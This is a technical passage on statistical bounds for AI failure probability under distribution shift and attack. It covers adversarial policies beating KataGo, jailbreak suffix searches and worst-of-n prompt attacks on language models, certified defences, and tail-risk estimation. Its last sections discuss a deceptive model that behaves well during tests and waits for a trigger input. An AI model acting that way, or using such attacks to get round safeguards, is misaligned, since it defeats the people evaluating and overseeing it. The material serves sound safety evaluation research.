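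A Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the sample cannot contain P0 if P0 is continuous, because every distribution in the neighbourhood gives zero probability to inputs outside the sample. Such neighbourhoods can still give accurate confidence bounds on an average. For small changes, kl(p, p0) is about (p − p0)²/(2p0(1 − p0)), so a radius of c/N allows the failure probability to rise by about √(2c) standard errors. With c = 1.92, this is 1.96 standard errors, the usual allowance in a 95% confidence interval. For 10,000 tests and a failure rate of 2%, the radius is 0.00019 and the allowance is 0.27 percentage points.

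Testers of a finished system rarely need a neighbourhood for this purpose, since they can count failures on fresh samples and calculate an ordinary confidence bound. The neighbourhood is more useful when designers use the same data to choose the system and to bound its failure probability, because a single bound then covers every system they might have chosen.

A radius chosen to cover sampling error supports claims only about the distribution that produced the sample, and it should shrink to zero as the data grow. Hu and colleagues contrast their work with earlier papers that reduce the radius as N increases. They keep theirs fixed because more training data does not remove the difference between training and use. Covering both sources of error requires adding the two radii. If P0 is within 0.02 of the sample and the later distribution is within 0.05 of P0, the later distribution is within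 0.07 of the sample.

### A radius from past shifts

Operators with several sites, or several years of data, can measure how far their distributions differ and use the largest difference as the radius. This is evidence about future drift if the future resembles the past. If the yearly shifts are equally likely to come in any order, the chance that the next one exceeds the largest of the previous 19 is at most 1 in 20. The argument fails if the operators enter a new market or an attacker appears.

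The shift is hard to measure in high dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a sphere in 500 dimensions, and the closest two were 1.25 apart. If an operator split those points into two halves and compared them, the measured W1 shift would be at least 1.25, because any transport plan has to move every point at least that far. The true shift is zero, since both halves come from the same distribution. Comparing two samples from the same site shows how large this error is, but it cannot recover a small real shift that the error hides.

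The operator can more easily compare the sites' distributions of a single safety score, such as a vehicle's smallest distance from an obstacle, because modest samples are enough to estimate the distribution of one number well. The resulting radius limits the shift in the score rather than in the inputs, so the operator has to measure the radius again for each new system.

If labelled data from a new site are available, the best approach is to measure the failure probability there directly. A radius based on past shifts is useful mainly for sites and years without data.

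### A radius from what the attacker can do

If the concern is an attacker, the radius should be based on what the attacker can do. An attacker who controls a share s of the inputs and can replace them with anything produces a distribution within total variation distance s of P0. If the attacker can change each of those inputs by at most ε, the distribution is also within W1 distance sε of P0. For example, changing 1% of digit images by 0.06 each shifts the distribution by at most 0.0006 in W1.

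In image research, ε is usually set by convention. A common limit on the change to each pixel value is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, on the grounds that people barely notice such changes. If no person looks at the images, the attacker can make larger changes.

The choice of radius can matter a great deal even when all the changes are too small to see. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives figures for DensePure, then one of the best certified defences for ImageNet photographs. Tripling the radius lowered DensePure's certified accuracy from 77.8% to 54.6%, so the upper bound on its adversarial risk rose from 22.2% to 45.4%. The essay describes changes at the larger radius as visually imperceptible.

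Testers can report p* for a range of radii instead of choosing just one. They can also start from the tolerable radius, derived earlier from a tolerable failure probability, and judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. This is often easier than choosing a radius in advance.

### Attackers who do not stay close

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers are rarely limited to small changes. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the attacks they outline include rotating an image, placing a patch on it, and searching real photographs for one the system gets wrong. The last changes no pixels. A low p* for small pixel changes gives no protection against such attacks.

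The game of Go illustrates the objection. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. An opponent cannot change a stone slightly, and only the rules of the game limit an attack.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo. The attacker leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group because KataGo misjudges the danger. The attacker won 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. More search before each move made KataGo harder to attack, but the attack still worked at ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several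 superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from positions typical of the attack, which KataGo's developer had already tried. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

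| KataGo version | Attack | Search steps per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, first defence | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, first defence | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, first defence | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, first defence | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
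| Second defence, after nine rounds | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Second defence, after nine rounds | newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps per move. In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid it. The new attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program. The transformer version played at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it too.

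Both kinds of training worked against the attacks they included but failed against variations that look minor to people. The version from the ninth round beat all the earlier attackers, and the first defence stopped the original attack completely. The new ring attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and Tseng and colleagues say humans find them all about equally easy to defend against. The ground-distance problem appears here too, because positions that people consider close can be far apart for the network.

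The most recent KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, and at that point none of the defences had withstood a newly trained attacker. Later versions may do better, but beating every known attack would not be strong evidence that they do.

Since no radius makes sense in Go, Tseng and colleagues define robustness by whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. The second criterion measures the computation needed to find a change instead of the size of the change.

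Defenders of small radii can reply that robustness to small changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. An attacker who can make any change can also make small ones, so a system that fails on most images after a change of 8/255 will do at least as badly against an attacker with more freedom. A high p* therefore shows a weakness, even though a low p* would rule out only one kind of attack.

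This reply is right when small changes are among the attacker's options. But an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot set each pixel in a passing car's camera, and a Go player cannot place a tenth of a stone. A p* calculated for changes that nobody can make may be higher than the failure probability under any possible attack. Training a network to pass this test may also make it worse at another test that matters more. The FAR.AI essay cites 2019 work by Tramèr and colleagues that found trade-offs between robustness to different kinds of change, such as small pixel changes and rotations.

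### Between the average and the worst case

The opposite objection is that p* is too pessimistic. One bad change among billions is enough to count an input as a failure, even if the change would never happen by accident. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures between p0 and the adversarial risk.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) measure the share of changes that cause a failure. Let s(x) be the probability that a random change of the permitted size makes the system fail on x. Ordinary sampling cannot estimate s(x) when it is tiny, so they draw random changes, keep those that bring the system closest to failure, generate new changes near these, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth of the changes, eight rounds reach events with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. The method can be applied to networks too large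 for an exact search.

Averaging s(x) over P0 gives the failure probability when every input receives a random change. The distribution of the changed inputs is in the W∞ neighbourhood, so this average is a lower bound on the adversarial risk. The bound can be very loose. For network A of Szegedy and colleagues, it is about 2.2% for changes of size 0.06, where the adversarial risk is 100%.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an input as a failure only if s(x) exceeds a tolerance ρ. At ρ = 0 this is essentially the adversarial risk, and raising ρ allows a larger share of bad changes. To train a network, they replace the highest loss near each image with the average loss over the worst share ρ of random changes, which is the conditional value-at-risk again. In their experiments, networks trained this way were nearly as accurate on unaltered images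 as ordinary networks and withstood most random changes. They also prove that, for simple models with many dimensions, the accuracy lost by requiring full robustness almost disappears once ρ is above zero.

This is partly because the requirement becomes very weak in high dimensions. For a linear classifier and an image whose nearest failure lies at a tenth of the permitted distance, a change of the full permitted length in a random direction causes a failure with probability about Φ(−0.1√n), where n is the number of values per image.

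| Values per image | Share of random changes that cause a failure |
|---|---|
| 784 | about 0.25% |
| 3,072 | about one in 70 million |
| 150,528 | less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

With ρ = 1%, all three images count as safe, yet an attacker who knows the right direction can make the classifier fail on each of them with a tenth of the allowed change. Szegedy's network A would also look good by this measure. Its average share of bad random changes was about 2.2%, so by Markov's inequality the share can exceed 10% for at most 22% of its images.

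These measures therefore suit changes that are not chosen to cause failures, such as those from dirt on a lens, vibration or electronic noise. For such changes, s(x) is the relevant probability, and the adversarial risk greatly overestimates it. Against a deliberate attacker, s(x) is informative only if the attacker has to guess. Someone who tries random changes needs 1/s(x) attempts on average, or about 400 for the smallest image in the table. An attacker who can submit many random variations of a prompt to a language model and keep the best one is in a similar position.

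## Failure probability of language models under chosen prompts

For a language model, the operating distribution P0 is a distribution over prompts, and a failure is an answer that the developer wants to rule out, such as instructions for making a poison.

### No agreed distance and no fixed answer

Counting edits is a poor way to measure how similar two prompts are. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas a small change to the pixels of an image rarely changes what the image shows. Translating a sentence into French changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Researchers have not agreed on a better ground distance for text.

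Even the number of edits depends on the unit. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one extra space can regroup the letters around it into different tokens. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a large effect of such regrouping on an automated attack that appends text to harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests when the tokens in its search matched those the model finally received, and on 9% when they did not.

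Answers are also random. The model draws each token from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. A prompt is then neither inside nor outside a failure set. Each prompt x has its own failure probability h(x), and the nominal failure probability is the average

p0 = E0[h(X)]

A p0 of 1% could mean that the model always fails on one prompt in a hundred, or that it fails 1% of the time on every prompt. A test that collects one answer per prompt cannot distinguish the two cases. But an attacker who knows which prompts fail can raise the failure rate to 100% in the first case, while no choice of prompt raises it above 1% in the second.

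### The worst of n prompts

Someone who wants a failure can draw n prompts from P0 and use the one that works best. Suppose for now that each prompt either always fails or never does. The attacker then succeeds unless all n prompts are harmless, so the failure probability is

1 − (1 − p0)^n

If p0 is 0.001% and the attacker tries 10,000 prompts, this is about 9.5%.

However the attacker chooses among the n draws, the failure probability is at most n·p0, or 10% in the example. For any set A of prompts, the chosen prompt can lie in A only if at least one of the n draws does, which has probability at most n·P0(A). The distribution of the chosen prompt therefore gives every set at most n times the probability that P0 gives it, so averaging h over this distribution gives at most n·p0.

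| Prompts tried | Upper bound n·p0 | 1 − (1 − p0)^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% |

When answers are random, an attacker who submits all n prompts and keeps any harmful answer still succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p0)^n. An attacker who instead finds the prompt with the highest h(x) and submits it once can do no better, and may do much worse. For example, choosing between prompts gains nothing if they all have the same failure probability.

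If each prompt either always fails or never does, the worst-case failure probability is exactly n·p0, capped at 100%, over all distributions that give no set of prompts more than n times its probability under P0. If answers are random, n·p0 is still an upper bound, but the worst case may be lower. The bound requires no ground distance, so it suits text. It is also much tighter here than the bound from a Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood, which would need a radius of about 8.2 to include every attacker of this kind and would then allow a failure probability of 76%.

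To keep such an attacker's chance of success below 1% over 10,000 attempts, p0 must be about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes three million tests without a failure.

The bound does not help against an attacker who constructs prompts instead of drawing them. Suppose an attacker searches for the best ending of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If P0 made all endings equally likely, each would have probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and n would have to be 10¹⁰⁰ to cover the one the attacker found. Such searches work well when the attacker has full access to the model. Chen and colleagues attacked three open models with 50 harmful requests each, first without defences and then with four deterministic defences. The models refused at most 2% of the requests in every case.

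### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

A developer may have only a thousand test prompts and expect a hundred thousand in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how high h(x) will be for the worst prompt in the larger set, even if no test prompt has produced a failure. They proceed in four steps:

1. Estimate h(x) for every test prompt, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
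2. Convert each value to a score, −ln(−ln h(x)), which rises with h(x).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, one of which, the Gumbel, gives a straight line.

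For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the line gives a failure probability of 0.0045% for the top 1% and 0.67% for the top 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of these values are 10 and 5, so a tenfold increase in prompts halves the negative logarithm. It falls to 2.5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.25 for the worst of 100,000, which gives forecast failure probabilities of 8% and 29%.

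To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely two Claude models, and the base models behind them, were to give one specific harmful answer to each request. They then made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

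The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If 72% of them were off by at most one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, because a model rarely gives one particular answer word for word. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

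The method was also tested on failures that the prompts did not request. The test used 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical assistance, along with multiple-choice questions in which one option was a bad choice, such as seeking power. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

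The total risk across many prompts can matter more than the risk from the worst one. If 500,000 prompts each have a failure probability of one in 100,000, choosing any one of them will rarely cause a failure, but running each prompt once gives a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 test requests to forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

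All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They therefore apply to an attacker who draws many prompts from P0 and picks the worst, but not to one who adapts to the model or to people who start using it in new ways. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and leave distribution shifts to later work.

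### Proven bounds for one prompt

A forecast can be too high or too low, so some researchers have looked for proofs. The easiest case is a fixed prompt, where only the answer varies. All possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The failure probability h(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers, but there are far too many to list.

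Adding up the probabilities of only some harmful paths still gives a valid lower bound. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for these paths using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing and generating text. They compare the average activations for harmful and harmless answers, and explore branches that are both likely and closer to the harmful average. The bound remains valid even when this method picks unhelpful branches, although the search then wastes time.

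In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for a dangerous recipe and allowed to generate 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The tree search gave a proven lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷. For another model and a similar request, the proven lower bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and sampling gave an upper bound of 26%. Each experiment covered several model settings and took about an hour on one H100 graphics processor.

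These intervals are too wide to support strong conclusions. The upper bounds are high mainly because 1,000 tokens allow so few answers, about 70 in the first case. Ten thousand harmless answers would lower the upper bound to 0.04%. A lower bound above zero proves that a harmful answer is possible, which helps developers who want examples to train against, but a lower bound cannot show that a prompt is safe.

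Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute upper and lower bounds on h(x) that hold with certainty. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer and checks each finished one against a fixed rule. Suppose the finished answers that break the rule have a total probability of 15%, and those that follow it have 60%. The remaining 25% belongs to unfinished answers, which may or may not break the rule, so h(x) is between 15% and 40%. The interval narrows as the search continues, and the user can stop at any time.

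They applied this to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and called a prompt risky if its failure probability was above 10%. In a test for toxic language, they proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the computation. The sampling method also proves its results with certainty, by adding up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it draws. A tester who accepts 95% confidence needs much less computation. If 30 of 100 sampled answers are toxic, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is between 21% and 40%.

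The search takes about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity. It needs access to the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it to test a closed model. The answers in the experiments were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of branches grows quickly with length.

### Bounds for a distribution of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues extended their result from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. They combined each ordinary test request with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts, drew 300 of these combined prompts at random for each task, and checked every one. The number of risky prompts in the sample gives a confidence bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution.

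One task tested whether models reveal email addresses from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each of the five models. An attacker who draws five prompts from this distribution therefore has at least a 93% chance of getting a risky one. On the toxicity task, the lower bound ranged from 14% for the best model to 90% for the worst.

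Their results also bound p0. For the model that did best on toxicity, the average failure probability over the 300 prompts was between 9% and 32%. Accounting for the random choice of prompts with Hoeffding's inequality widens this to about 1% to 39%. Neither interval applies to a different distribution of prompts. If no prompt becomes more than n times as likely, the failure probability is at most n times p0. Using the upper limit of 39%, this bound is 78% for n = 2, and for n = 3 it is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

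A related certificate covers judges, the language models that many developers use to classify answers as safe or unsafe. A judge fails when it misclassifies an answer. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the probability of failure using the same examples that trained the judge. Their bound adds a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. By restricting training to a few adjustable numbers, they shortened this description to about 80 bits in the smallest case.

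With 792 examples and no errors, an 80-bit description gives an upper bound of about 8% on the error rate. An error-free separate test of the same size would give a bound of 0.4%, but would require another 792 labelled examples. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, the certified error of five judges was between 17% and 23%, while a standard form of fine-tuning gave no useful bound. Lamb and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds if the prompts, the model that answers them or that model's settings change.

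### Bounds for edited prompts

Randomised certificates exist for text as well as images. For text, the defender hides or replaces random tokens instead of adding noise to pixels. Chen and colleagues use this method to certify safety detectors, which flag harmful prompts. A failure here is a harmful prompt that the detector misses.

Suppose the defender masks each token independently with probability β, and an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the mask hides all the replaced tokens, and the detector receives the same input as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, the detector misses the prompt whenever any replaced token stays visible. The attack can therefore lower the detection rate by at most 1 − β^d.

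| Tokens replaced | Largest drop, half of all tokens masked | Largest drop, 90% masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 75 points | 19 points |
| 5 | 97 points | 41 points |
| 20 | 100 points | 88 points |

A useful guarantee thus requires a detector that recognises harmful prompts from a small fraction of their tokens. Replacing tokens at random instead of masking them gives a guarantee at least as strong for the same detection rate. With random replacement, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in a prompt. They certified a detector based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 substitutions when the attacker could change only a reserved stretch at the end. The defender has to run the detector on many altered copies of each prompt to estimate the detection rate.

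Attacks alone would have made the models look safer. With three randomised defences, the models still refused 62% to 88% of harmful requests under the attack that adds a 20-token ending. Chen and colleagues doubt that the defences are this robust, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. They think the randomness mostly hampers the attack's search for an effective ending.

Such a certificate covers some shifts in the distribution of prompts. If a fraction *a* of harmful prompts has no certificate against two substitutions, the detector misses at most that fraction under any shift that replaces up to two tokens in each prompt. If a shift replaces μ tokens per prompt on average, the bound is *a* + μ/3, because at most μ/3 of the prompts can have three or more tokens replaced. Paraphrases usually replace far more tokens than these bounds can usefully cover.

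### Bounds for any prompt

A developer can avoid measuring distances between prompts by limiting the model's answers instead. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) do this for systems with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions, in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. They train a small second model, the guide, only on text from that domain. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so an attacker cannot steer it directly.

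The main model proposes an answer y to the prompt x. The system releases it only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's probability G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a setting. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. For every prompt x, the probability of releasing y is then at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

This holds because a single attempt produces y with the main model's probability, and the system releases y only when that probability is below the threshold. Making T attempts multiplies the probability by at most T. For example, if the guide gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of one in a thousand, G(y) is 10⁻³⁰. With k = 5 and one attempt, no prompt can elicit that answer with a probability above about 10⁻¹⁵.

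The argument resembles the one for the worst of n prompts, with the guide in place of P0 and the threshold in place of n. Both arguments use a limit on the largest ratio between two probabilities. The logarithm of this largest ratio is the Rényi divergence of order infinity.

For the medical system, Emde and colleagues used a main model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. They certified the system's behaviour on a sample of answers about other subjects. When they limited the probability of each of these answers to 10⁻⁵, the score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, because the system also rejected some correct answers. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

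A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 300 million a year. Even if all of them were attacks, a limit of 10⁻⁵ would allow a given forbidden answer at most about 3,000 times a year on average, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ would allow it less than once.

This guarantee holds under every distribution of prompts, but it limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately. Harmful instructions can take millions of forms, and limiting each of a million answers to 10⁻⁵ gives no useful limit on their total probability. Nobody can list all the forms, so Emde and colleagues certify only a finite sample. The guide also ignores context, so one trained on tax advice would accept "Once a year" as an answer to a question about showers, where it is a bad answer, as well as to one about tax returns, where it is sensible.

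| Certificate | Held fixed | Free to vary | Shifts in the prompt distribution it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | one prompt | the answer | none |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | a distribution of prompts | the prompt drawn and the answer | none |
| Lamb and colleagues | prompts, answering model and settings | the prompt and answer drawn | none |
| Chen and colleagues | original prompts | a few tokens in each | small edits |
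| Emde and colleagues | a forbidden answer | the prompt | all |

### Estimating the tail without finding a failure

Some failures are so harmful that even one is too many. Suppose a developer wants at most a 1% chance of any catastrophic answer in a billion uses. Then p0 must be at most 10⁻¹¹, and by the rule of three, testing this would take 300 billion answers without a catastrophe.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating such probabilities from the structure of the network, without finding an input that causes a failure. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A tester could estimate this by measuring how often each feature is active on ordinary inputs, without ever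 seeing all 20 active together.

To estimate the failure probability of a whole network, the organisation describes working through it one layer at a time. The tester approximates the first layer's activations with a simple distribution, such as a normal one, then calculates the normal distribution that best fits the next layer, and repeats this up to the last layer. The method also requires a catastrophe detector, a program that recognises catastrophic actions, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably.

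Part of the motivation for estimating failure probability is the concern that a system might behave well whenever it suspects a test and do harm later. Such a system would probably sometimes mistake a test for real use, but perhaps too rarely for testers to catch it. Its probability of a catastrophic action would still be far higher than a harmless system's, since complex harmful plans do not arise by accident. Even a rough estimate of that probability could therefore be enough to distinguish the two.

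The independence assumption can fail badly. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no value in one layer, compute it again in the next, and report whether the two agree. They always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin tosses puts the chance of agreement at 50%. Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this and other reasons, and in its early experiments the approach did no better than importance sampling. Accurate estimates are also infeasible in general, because the problem is at least NP-hard. The organisation hopes only for estimates good enough to detect a system that causes harm deliberately.

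The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. Testers could widen P0 by adding noise, or sample from the process that a red team (people who try to provoke failures) uses to write prompts. If that process had a one in a trillion chance of producing a catastrophic prompt, an estimate might reveal the danger even if the team would never find the prompt. But a deceptive system might wait for an input that the team cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. The estimate would miss this failure if the distribution left out that input.
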